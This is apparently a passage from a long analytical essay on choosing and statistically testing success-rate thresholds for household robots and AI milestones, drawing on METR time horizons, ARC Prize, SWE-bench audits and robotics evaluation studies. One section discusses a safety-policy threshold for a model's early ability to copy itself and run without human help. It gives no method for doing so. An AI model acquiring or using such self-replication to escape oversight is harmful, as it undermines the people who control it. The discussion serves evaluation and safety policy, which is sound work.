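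Supervision can also reduce the loss from a failure, because an owner who watches the robot can catch a vase it drops. Suppose a success is worth 10 and an unwatched failure loses 50, while close watching subtracts 4 per attempt and reduces the loss from a failure to 5. The owner breaks even at a success rate of 83 percent without watching and 60 percent with it. At 80 percent, she loses 2 per attempt without watching and gains 3 if she watches. Above about 91 percent, she does better to leave the robot alone.

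For home robots, the rate for unsupervised work is usually the relevant one, because someone who buys a robot to save time gains little by standing next to it. Fortune's *Beyond the CES hype* (2026) argues that another human is not the answer in the home, though it describes two other technologies that relied on people for supervision: lifts kept their human operators after push buttons had made the job easy, and card companies brought people back in to handle transactions flagged by fraud-detection software.

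### The reliability that engineers ask for

Engineers who deploy robots in warehouses want success rates far above 80 percent. Nomagic, which sells warehouse robots, says that a robot picking 600 items an hour with a 5 percent failure rate causes 30 accidents an hour. It puts the necessary success rate at 99.9 percent, which would mean one failure every 100 minutes. A vendor benefits from a standard that rivals' demonstrations don't meet, but independent evidence also supports a high standard. Roboticists interviewed for Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* put the reliability of robots already working in warehouses above 99 percent, and possibly 99.9 percent. Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* says that a policy with an 80 percent success rate makes a great demo video, while warehouses and operating rooms need reliability "measured in nines".

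Each extra nine in a system's success rate, from 90 percent to 99 to 99.9, cuts failures tenfold. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team for Tesla's self-driving cars, calls progress in that field a "march of nines." In his experience, each nine takes about the same amount of work. If that also holds for robots, one that succeeds 80 percent of the time is less than a quarter of the way to 99.9 percent (0.7 of three nines), and going from 70 to 80 percent is less than a fifth of one nine.

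Cars need such high reliability because a failure can kill someone. A robot that picks up socks can fail more often, but one that carries boiling water near a toddler might need to be as reliable as a car. Epoch AI estimates that a general-purpose robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90 percent reliability would create a large consumer market, even at around $20,000. But it argues that reliability on each task matters less in a home than the range of tasks a robot can do and its ability to handle unfamiliar pans, duvets and furniture. An owner might therefore accept a lower success rate from a robot that can attempt nearly everything, if its failures are harmless.

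Robots still succeed well under 90 percent of the time on some household jobs. Physical Intelligence trained its robots specifically for a set of challenges that included peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out, and they succeeded 52 percent of the time (Understanding AI, 2026). If a success is worth 10 and supervising each attempt costs 1, using a robot with that success rate pays only if a failure costs less than 8.75.

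Because the cost of failure varies so much between jobs, an owner can't judge from one average whether a robot is useful. Suppose picking up toys and carrying hot soup are equally common jobs. A failure costs 2 with toys and 50 with soup, a success at either is worth 10, and supervision costs 1.

| Robot | Toys (break-even 25%) | Soup (break-even 85%) | Average success rate | Average gain per job |
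|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 75% | −4.8 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 75% | +3.6 |

Both robots fall in the middle of Wang He's range, but robot A does more harm than good. Its owner would soon stop asking it for soup, and would then gain 8.4 each time it picked up toys. A measure of usefulness should reflect that choice. The tester could work out a break-even success rate for each job and report coverage, the share of jobs on which the robot exceeds that rate. Robot A would score 50 percent and robot B 100 percent.

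### What people achieve on the same tasks

Human performance rarely gives a single percentage, though it looks like a natural standard. In 2024, ARC Prize offered $600,000 to the first team whose program solved 85 percent of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within strict limits on computing. The threshold was close to an early estimate by Aysja Johnson and colleagues at New York University, who found in 2021 that people solved an average of 84 percent of a sample of 40 puzzles.

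In a larger study, *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues found lower figures. They had 1,729 people attempt the 800 public puzzles, with three tries at each. On average, participants solved 76.2 percent of the training puzzles and 64.2 percent of the harder evaluation puzzles. Two people who tried the hidden set scored 97 and 98 percent. The same target was therefore higher than the average human score on the public puzzles but well below both scores on the hidden set.

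OpenAI's o3 passed 85 percent in December 2024, using more computing power than the competition allowed. For its 2025 competition, ARC Prize moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but kept the target at 85 percent. The average test-taker solved about 60 percent of these, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. The target was therefore much harder relative to people than before, and 85 percent no longer meant "human level".

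As a human standard for household work, 70 to 80 percent is far too low, because most adults almost never fail at everyday chores such as fetching a glass of water. A cleaner who failed at a quarter of such tasks would soon lose the job. Wang He's August wording limits the test to tasks that people can do without special learning, which are the ones they do most reliably.

Wang He's range looks more reasonable if the policy is compared with a person operating the same robot. Human operators succeeded about 76 percent of the time in RoboDojo and about 81 percent in the π0.7 shirt-folding test. A policy that matched them would be getting about as much out of the hardware as a person could. These rates are near Wang He's range, but they come from one simulated benchmark and one chore. They also depend on the hardware, since better robot hands would make the operators more successful and raise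 the standard.

People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so a fixed percentage can demand better-than-human performance on long ones. A discussion of *Improved visualizations of METR Time Horizons paper* makes this point about charts of software tasks at 99 percent reliability, where human accuracy on some tasks may be below 90 or even 80 percent. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore replaces the fixed percentage with the reliability of METR's human test-takers and looks for the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than they are. By this measure, the time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. The result depends heavily on the human data, which METR gives little emphasis. Those data may understate human ability, since a contractor who gave up on a six-hour task may have been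 bored rather than incapable.

A percentile scale ranks the system against people, so it doesn't require choosing a success rate. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people with the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English.

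This works well for a skill such as chess, where people differ widely, but badly for chores. If nine adults in ten always manage to fetch the water, a robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time ranks in the bottom tenth. To rank the people who always succeed, the tester would have to measure something else, such as speed or neatness.

The scale also needs a percentage of tasks. Morris and colleagues count a system as competent AGI if it reaches the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but they don't specify what share counts as "most". They also don't require physical tasks. Zhang Wei's definition sets both the percentile and the percentage of tasks at 80, but he gives no more reason for either number than the other founders do.

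### What a test can measure

METR uses 50 percent for its best-known results largely because that level is easier to measure. It gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task lengths at which this curve crosses 50 and 80 percent.

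A model's time horizon can vary greatly with the success rate chosen. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent. The first figure is nearly 11 times the second, though both describe the same model and the same attempts. A headline that Claude "can do five-hour tasks" would be roughly right only if it meant 50 percent success.

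METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short. Short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to time people on them reliably. Broken tasks and choices of method would also affect the result much more.

The shape of the curve explains much of this. If T(q) is the task length at which the model succeeds with probability q, a logistic curve gives

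ln(T(0.5) / T(q)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) / b

where b measures how steeply success falls with length. The right-hand side is 1.39/b at 80 percent and 4.60/b at 99 percent, or 3.3 times as much. Extending the curve through Opus 4.5's two published values puts its 99 percent horizon at about 7 seconds.

A different curve gives a very different answer. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* considers a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under that model, the 99 percent horizon is about 1.4 percent of the 50 percent horizon, or about 4 minutes for Opus 4.5. The model doesn't fit Opus 4.5 well, since it predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27. But the two curves agree exactly at 50 percent and differ by a factor of almost 40 at 99 percent, so a claim about very high reliability needs direct measurements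 at that level.

Even the 50 percent figure is rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length often shift the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original research's main authors complains that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

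*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* separates two meanings of "80 percent success": an 80 percent chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, and an 80 percent average over randomly chosen tasks of that length. At high success rates, unusually hard tasks pull the average down more than unusually easy ones push it up, so the horizon is shorter under the second meaning. METR's figure roughly follows the first. A milestone about a share of tasks needs the second, because its score is an average over the whole task population, including the hardest tasks.

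A model can be much more reliable on some tasks at its 50 percent horizon than on others of the same length. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's choice of 50 percent makes sense for tracking progress, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates and METR expects horizons at higher reliabilities to do the same. For a milestone about usefulness, convenience isn't a good enough reason to choose 50 percent. But the percentage should also be one that an affordable test could confirm, and 99.9 percent on thousands of different household tasks probably isn't.

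### Ceilings set by faulty tests

A threshold can also be too high for the test. If the checker rejects some correct work, even a perfect system will score below 100 percent, and the highest score it can get without cheating may be below the threshold.

OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. In an audit published in February 2026, it examined the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the set. At least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task description never mentions.

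That amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A system that solved every problem correctly but passed none of the flawed tests would score about 83.6 percent. To reach an 80 percent threshold without passing any flawed tests, a system would have to solve 95.7 percent of the sound problems (80 / 83.6). It could reach a 90 percent threshold only by also passing some of the flawed tests, either by guessing what they require or by remembering the published fixes. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score above 83.6 percent might be evidence of contamination instead of skill.

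Mathematics benchmarks have faulty answers too. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of them. Not every error makes a correct answer fail, so the highest achievable score on the old version could have been above 58 percent. But nobody could have known before the correction whether a 90 percent threshold was achievable. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set's 43 hardest problems, so the remaining faults evidently don't prevent a very high score.

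A tester setting a household milestone could find the highest pass rate to expect by having people do the chores under the same rules, with the same judges. If competent adults pass only 92 percent of the time, some instructions are unclear or some judges are too strict. The tester should fix the faulty tasks before any robot attempts them. Lowering the threshold after a robot has tried them would be worse, because nobody could tell whether the tester was correcting the test or helping the robot.

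### The cost of a wrong verdict

The right threshold depends partly on whether it is more harmful to declare a milestone reached too early or too late. This matters most for dangerous capabilities. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to very risky decisions. An overly strict test can needlessly restrict useful models and make people stop trusting it.

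If a missed danger does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds F / (F + M). When a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, this threshold is 10 percent. A developer in this position should choose a pass mark low enough to trigger precautions well before it is sure of the danger.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to stronger protections once a model reached certain capabilities. One was an early ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The test for this ability was to consist of simpler tasks that would take an expert 2 to 8 hours, such as exploiting a security hole in a website. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in 10 tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least 50 percent of the tasks.

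In coverage notation, the threshold is C(0.1) ≥ 50 percent. With ten attempts at each of the policy's five example tasks, a model could reach the threshold by passing three tasks once each, an overall success rate of 6 percent (3 of 50 attempts). Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10 percent success rate much higher without much trouble. It also called 50 percent a conservative choice that left a safety buffer in case a model improved between tests.

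The main text of the same policy, however, describes the threshold as a "50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks. Read literally, that means 25 successes in 50 attempts, more than eight times as many as the intended rule requires. The appendix makes that rule clear, but a reader who saw only the 50% figure would expect the warning to come much later than intended.

Another weakness of the task share, according to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, is that a boundary of half the tasks at a 10 percent pass rate is hard to translate into risk to society. The paper favors thresholds that state the risk itself, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. These would directly address what people care about, but no test produces such a number.

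Anthropic later dropped the percentage. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has a threshold for AI research that a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. An earlier checkpoint is whether the model can perform "a wide range" of 2 to 8 hour software tasks by itself, with no share specified. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the February 2026 version replaced the research threshold and a higher one with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

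These definitions describe something more important than success on five tasks, but they are harder to apply. Shortly before the February revision, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. Explaining the revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them.

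Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, closely connected to the threat, and easy for experts to agree on once the results are in. The 2023 rule did well on measurement and agreement, while its successors are more closely connected to the threat. Other companies also have difficulty meeting all three criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies, and all 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

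A milestone for useful robots doesn't need a safety margin of this kind. If anything, the threshold should be on the high side, because declaring the milestone too early misleads buyers and investors, while declaring it too late mostly delays recognition of a machine that people can already try. But a regulator who needs time to write safety rules for home robots might reasonably want an alarm at 50 percent, with a separate name so that nobody mistakes it for the ChatGPT moment.

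### The case for 70 to 80 percent

Wang He justifies this level by saying it would match the conversational ability of early chat models. As reported, he gives no success rate for those models. Even if the rates were the same, robots wouldn't necessarily be as useful, because their failures have worse consequences.

The strongest argument for a figure like 75 percent is that it indicates general ability, and that reliability will follow. A robot that completes 75 percent of tasks nobody prepared it for probably needs only a little practice to do many of them well. Generalist AI's models improved greatly with a little training on each task, and Wang He's August requirement that amateurs be able to adapt the model is consistent with this argument. But Generalist AI's evidence comes from a few tasks it chose itself, and practice may help much less when a robot keeps dropping things because its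 hands are poor.

This argument supports a number well above 50 percent and below the reliability of a finished product, but it doesn't show that 70 to 80 percent is a better choice than 65 or 85. A milestone's author who wants to keep Wang He's range should pick one number from it, such as 75 percent on unseen tasks, and add a second threshold of at least 90 percent after a stated amount of practice by the customer. The first threshold would test whether the robot is general, and the second would test whether a household has a reason to keep it.

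## Testing whether a system has reached the threshold

Suppose a household robot completes 80 of 100 tasks. Its true success rate, the share it would complete over endlessly many tasks of the same kind, may be lower or higher than 80 percent. A robot with a true rate of 75 percent would, by luck, complete at least 80 of 100 tasks about 15 percent of the time. A tester therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, preferably before the first attempt.

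### One success rate

Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range around the measured rate. If they repeated the whole test many times and worked out the interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, uses the Wilson interval, which never goes below 0 or above 100 percent:

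(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 80 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 71 to 87 percent. The true rate could easily be below 80 percent, so this result doesn't show that the robot has passed an 80 percent threshold.

An exact binomial test gives the number of successes that would show it. The tester assumes that the true rate is exactly 80 percent and calculates how often such a robot would get k or more successes in n attempts:

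P(X ≥ k) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × 0.8ⁱ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With 100 attempts, this probability is 8.0 percent for 86 successes and 4.7 percent for 87, so the pass mark at the usual 5 percent level is 87. By the same standard, 72 or fewer successes show that the true rate is below 80 percent. A result from 73 to 86 is inconclusive.

| Attempts | 95 percent interval if 80 percent succeed | Successes that show a rate above 80 percent |
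|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 to 94% | not possible |
| 20 | 58 to 92% | 20 |
| 50 | 67 to 89% | 45 |
| 100 | 71 to 87% | 87 |
| 200 | 74 to 85% | 170 |
| 400 | 76 to 84% | 334 |

Ten attempts are too few even if all of them succeed, because a robot with a true success rate of 80 percent will succeed on all ten about 11 percent of the time. Yet many robotics papers run only ten. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) runs ten trials per method and task, but it does report the wide uncertainty intervals that result. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found 39 papers that gave the number of real trials per task or condition, most often ten, and another 19 that reported experiments on a real robot without giving the number of trials. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers in this field typically report 10 to 20 trials per condition and no interval.

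A strict pass mark also fails many robots that meet the threshold. A robot with a true success rate of 85 percent has only about a 35 percent chance of reaching 87 successes in 100 attempts, compared with 88 percent for a robot with a true rate of 90 percent. To give the 85 percent robot an 80 percent chance of passing, the tester needs about 370 attempts.

The milestone could instead require only 80 successes in 100. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent would then pass 56 percent of the time, and a slightly worse robot would pass nearly as often. The stricter rule seems better for a ChatGPT moment, because announcing one too early is worse than announcing it too late, but the choice of rule has to be part of the milestone's definition.

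### Many attempts in the same home

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Attempts in the same home are rarely independent, because they share a floor, lighting and furniture. Understanding Robots describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that coped with almost every surface until an extremely high-friction carpet tripped it up. In a home with that carpet, most errands would fail for the same reason, so a tester would learn little from repeated failures there.

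Statisticians measure this with the within-home correlation ρ. For results that are either success or failure, it equals the variance of the true success rate between homes divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. If the average is 80 percent and ρ is 0.1, the homes' true rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. With m attempts in each home, the tester divides the total number of attempts by

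1 + (m − 1)ρ

to get the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information. For 1,000 attempts in 20 homes, m is 50 and the divisor is 5.9, so the test is worth about 170 independent attempts. A measured rate of 80 percent then has an interval of 73 to 85 percent. Someone who ignored the clustering would report 77 to 82.

Running more attempts in the same 20 homes would hardly help, because the test could never be equivalent to more than 200 independent attempts (20 / 0.1). Spreading the same 1,000 attempts across 100 homes would be equivalent to about 526.

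The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a tester can't know the true value before the test. Afterward, it is safest to treat each home's success rate as one result and calculate the interval from how much those rates vary. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous running can also make trials correlated. Results from 20 homes may therefore still be correlated if the same robot and operator were used in all of them.

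Tasks form clusters too. Like GPT-5 on METR's tasks, a system may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others, so repeating a task adds little information about the rest. *SHAPE* (2026), a study of robot hands, ran six tasks 20 times each and calculated an interval for the average. With general weights w, success rates p and n attempts per task, the variance behind such an interval is

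V = (w₁²p₁(1 − p₁) + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂) + …) / n

This measures the uncertainty about those six tasks well, but leaves out the uncertainty about every other task. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* therefore counts objects rather than attempts, and requires 93 objects to get within ten percentage points. For a claim about everyday tasks, the tester should draw a new task for nearly every attempt, choosing each task with a probability equal to its weight. The unweighted share of successes then estimates the weighted score directly.

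### What trials cost

The start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on six robots, its head of operations told Understanding Robots. Assuming an eight-hour working day, each trial averaged 27 minutes of robot time. Someone usually has to reset the scene after every run, and robots overheat or break.

Other estimates are much lower. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* allows one minute per run, not counting repairs and scoring, which fits 942 runs into about 16 hours. It also reports that *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests real robots with almost no human supervision, completed about 850 runs in 24 hours. But AutoEval takes one to three hours to set up a scene and saves time by reusing it, which doesn't suit a test of unfamiliar homes.

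Travel changes the best plan. If moving into a home costs as much time as r attempts, the most efficient number of attempts per home is

m = √(r(1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose each attempt takes half an hour and each move takes four hours, so r is 8. With a correlation of 0.1, the best m is about 8.5. Compare two plans that provide almost exactly the same information:

| Plan | Attempts | Equivalent independent attempts | Robot time |
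|---|---|---|---|
| 20 homes, 50 attempts each | 1,000 | 169.5 | 580 hours |
| 36 homes, 8 attempts each | 288 | 169.4 | 288 hours |

Six robots working eight hours a day would finish the larger plan in 12 days and the smaller one in six. With either plan, the robots would have to complete about 85 percent of their attempts to show that their true success rate is above 80 percent.

Simulation can reduce the number of real trials a test needs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate a confidence interval for the real success rate. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts real results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives it as up to a quarter of the real trials when the match is good and none when it is poor. It also cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts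 in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm at the same task. For a test in strangers' homes, someone would also have to model every home, and modeling a home may well take longer than driving to it.

### Testing the two-level rule

Wang Xingxing's double formula, 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar environments, requires a second test that counts homes instead of attempts. If exactly 80 percent of all homes would pass, 14 randomly chosen homes would all pass 4.4 percent of the time (0.8¹⁴), and 13 would all pass 5.5 percent of the time. A tester therefore needs at least 14 homes without a failure to show, at the 5 percent significance level, that more than 80 percent pass. The minimum rises to 22 homes if one fails and 30 if two fail.

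This assumes that the tester knows in which homes the robot passes, but each home's result is an estimate of the robot's true success rate there. The table shows how often the robot would pass at different true rates if passing requires completing 80 percent of the tasks in the test.

| True rate in the home | Passes with 20 tasks | Passes with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 2% |
| 75% | 41% | 15% |
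| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 85% | 83% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

A robot whose true success rate is exactly 80 percent in every home satisfies the double formula everywhere, but would fail the 20-task test in more than a third of homes. Its chance of passing in all 14 homes is about 0.2 percent. Even a robot that completes 90 percent of tasks in every home has only a 54 percent chance. If the tester visits 30 homes and allows failures in up to two, the second robot's chance rises to 86 percent. A fair test therefore needs more homes than the minimum of 14 required for a verdict.

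A robot that falls short can also pass by luck. A robot that completes every task in 78 percent of homes and 79 percent of tasks in the rest misses the double formula on both counts. But it has a 59 percent chance of passing a 20-task test in each of the weaker homes, and so a 91 percent chance in a random home. It would pass in all 14 homes in about one test out of four, although the calculation put the error rate below 5 percent. Testing more tasks per home reduces such errors, except in homes where the true rate is very close to the cut-off.

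The double formula requires testing more tasks in each home than a simple average does. The most efficient way to measure an average is to test about eight tasks in each of many homes, but eight tasks are far too few to tell whether the system's success rate in a given home is above 80 percent. Testing 20 tasks in each of 30 homes would take 420 hours of robot time, under the same assumptions as before.

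The combined rule, which requires an average of 80 percent and at least 50 percent in nine out of ten homes, is easier to test because its cut-off for each home is lower. Showing that more than 90 percent of homes reach this cut-off takes at least 29 homes, all of which must reach it, so the 36-home plan is large enough. A robot that completes 85 percent of tasks in every home would complete at least four of the eight tasks in all 36 homes about 90 percent of the time, because few of its homes would score near the cut-off.

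### Stopping early

A tester who stops early after 40 successes in a row can't rely on the binomial test's error rate, which holds only if the tester fixed the number of attempts beforehand. Suppose a tester checks after 50 attempts, with a pass mark of 45, and continues to 100 if the robot falls short. A robot with a true rate of 80 percent then passes 7.7 percent of the time instead of 4.7. If the tester checked after every attempt and never gave up, the robot would be certain to pass eventually.

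Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that adding trials to an inconclusive test in this way is p-hacking, which invalidates the statistical guarantee. They propose a sequential test for comparing two robot policies. After each pair of trials, the tester uses a stopping rule that accounts for the repeated checks to decide whether to stop or continue. The method needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

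The same idea works for testing a single robot against a fixed threshold, such as an 80 percent success rate. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. Each factor is the probability of that result for a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time, divided by its probability for one that succeeds 80 percent of the time (0.9/0.8 and 0.1/0.2). If the robot's true success rate is 80 percent or less, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and announce a pass as soon as the score reaches 20.

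Twenty-six straight successes are enough to pass. A robot with a true success rate of 97 percent would need about 33 attempts on average, and one with a true rate of 90 percent about 83. Because the test can stop early, it has a stricter passing mark than the fixed test. A robot still in the test after 100 attempts needs 90 successes to pass, compared with 87 in the fixed test. The tester should also set a maximum number of attempts, since the test could otherwise continue indefinitely for a robot just below the threshold.

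*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended sequential comparison to partial credit and reduced the amount of testing by up to 70 percent compared with fixed-size tests. Part of that reduction comes from the partial credit itself, which a milestone about completed tasks can't use. The extension is still useful because it accepts any result between 0 and 1, so a tester can enter each home's success rate as a single result. Doing so also accounts for the correlation between attempts in the same home.

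### How robotics laboratories run their tests

The Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team ran one of the most careful published tests, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team tested whether training a policy on hundreds of tasks makes it better at learning a particular one. They ran 1,800 real trials, with 50 per task, policy and condition.

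For each bundle of runs, the operators arranged the objects once, ran every policy from that arrangement in random order, and restored it after each run. They placed the objects accurately by matching the live camera picture to a transparent image of the intended scene. They didn't know which policy was running. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 percent of cases.

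Even with these precautions, a success rate of 80 percent over 50 trials has an uncertainty interval of 67 to 89 percent. The Toyota team concluded that there is a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". After the tests, the team discovered an error in how it had scaled the training data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so it checked the error's effect in simulation.

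The study compares policies, so not all of its methods suit testing for a milestone. The team aimed for tasks that policies would complete about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. They acknowledge that changing the difficulty of the tasks can raise or lower the absolute success rates. A test against a fixed threshold therefore needs tasks from the population that the milestone names.

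Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, spread their tests over seven universities. An evaluator set up any scene and task, and a central server assigned two policies without revealing their names. The evaluator ran them one after the other from the same starting position, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100 and said which was better. Evaluators made 612 of these comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the remaining five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs.

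The ranking from the comparisons matched these exhaustive results more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This supports testing in many places with few repeats, although the check somewhat favoured RoboArena because the exhaustive results came from the same tasks and scenes as its comparisons. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises the project for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

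A ranking can't show whether a policy has reached a percentage milestone. In the standard model behind such rankings, the probability that policy A beats policy B depends only on the difference between their ability scores. The ranking would stay the same if every policy became equally better or worse, so the top-ranked policy may still fail most tasks.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, keep both kinds of information. Their operators also compare two unnamed policies on the same task, but the ranking uses whether each one succeeded. If σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, policy p succeeds at task t with probability

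σ(θₚ − βₜ)

where θ is the policy's ability and β is the task's difficulty. Two successes suggest that the task was easy and two failures that it was hard, whereas a plain preference would record a tie in both cases. By choosing pairs whose order was still uncertain, the project could reach roughly 90 percent agreement with its final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, instead of about 1,000 with random pairs.

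The project took 41 days and up to 30 full-time operators to make 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. Even if all 30 had worked every day, each would have averaged about nine runs a day. At that pace, a 288-attempt test would take ten operators about three days.

In both projects, the evaluators chose the tasks. Atreya and colleagues see this as an advantage because people can set harder tasks as robots improve. In a milestone test, making the tasks harder would be a serious flaw, because the success rate could stay at 50 percent for years while the robots got much better. A milestone test could use the same sites, operators and hidden names, but it should draw its tasks from the published list.

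### Faults that more attempts don't fix

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the results. If the test is biased in the robot's favour, more attempts will narrow the interval around a success rate that is too high. The examples below are hypothetical, except the one about the mug.

| Fault | Effect on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer leaves out hard tasks | Raises it | A robot completes 72 percent of all tasks. Without the tenth at which it always fails, it scores 80 percent. |
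| The tester stops at a good moment | Raises it | One extra check, after 50 attempts, increases false passes from 4.7 to 7.7 percent. |
| The developer reports the best of several versions | Raises it | Five versions are equally good. After 50 attempts each, the best result is on average about 6 points too high. |
| Whoever resets the scene helps the robot | Raises it | A robot grasps a cup 90 percent of the time with the handle towards it and 50 percent with the handle away. Turning the handle the right way three times in four gives 80 percent instead of 70. |
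| The judges know the system and want it to pass | Raises it | One attempt in ten is borderline. Passing all of these instead of half adds 5 points. |
| Nobody enforces a time limit | Raises it | Toyota's policies turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation. Applying the simulator's time limit to the real runs removed most of the difference. |
| The tester drops runs that end in a breakdown | Raises it | A robot completes 75 of 100 tasks and overheats in 6. Without those 6 runs, it scores 80 percent. |
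| A rival's staff run the test carelessly | Lowers it | They leave a camera out of position after a collision. |
| Judges make random mistakes | Moves it towards 50 percent | If they misjudge 2.3 percent of successes and failures alike, a rate of 80 percent becomes 78.6. |

Most of these faults raise the result, and a company that tests its own robot controls nearly all of them. An outside tester can prevent several by drawing the starting positions at random along with the tasks and by counting every attempt that begins. In the fixed-task part of their project, for example, Nguyen and colleagues count a run as a failure with no progress if an operator stops it to prevent damage. When they ended two series early for safety, they scored all the remaining trials as zero.

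Hiding the robot's identity is hard when there is only one robot to test. The tester could mix in runs where a person controls the same robot remotely, and have judges who weren't present score all the recordings. The judges then couldn't be sure which runs to score leniently, and the human-controlled runs would show how much of the task population the hardware can complete.

In the real-robot part of RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues standardise the hardware, lighting and resets and let developers connect their policies remotely. Using the same conditions for everyone makes comparisons fairer, but no number of trials in such a set-up can replace a sample of unfamiliar homes.

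### Reading a company's claim

The following points can help readers assess a claim such as "our robot completes 80 percent of unseen tasks." *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* proposes several of them as part of a minimum record for robot tests.

- Look for the number of successes and the number of attempts. A percentage without them has no interval, and fewer than 14 attempts can't show a rate above 80 percent even if all of them succeed.
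- Count the homes and the different tasks. A thousand attempts in one kitchen are evidence about that kitchen.
- Find out who chose the tasks, and whether they did so before or after seeing the robot try them.
- Check for possible overlap between the test and the training data, including objects and places as well as tasks.
- See whether the company fixed the number of attempts beforehand or used a proper sequential rule. If it says neither, it may have stopped at a good moment.
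- Compare the number of attempts reported with the number started. Breakdowns, safety stops and human rescues belong among the failures.
- Ask who reset the scenes and judged the results, and whether they knew which system they were watching.
- Look at the results for each task and each home, not just the average.
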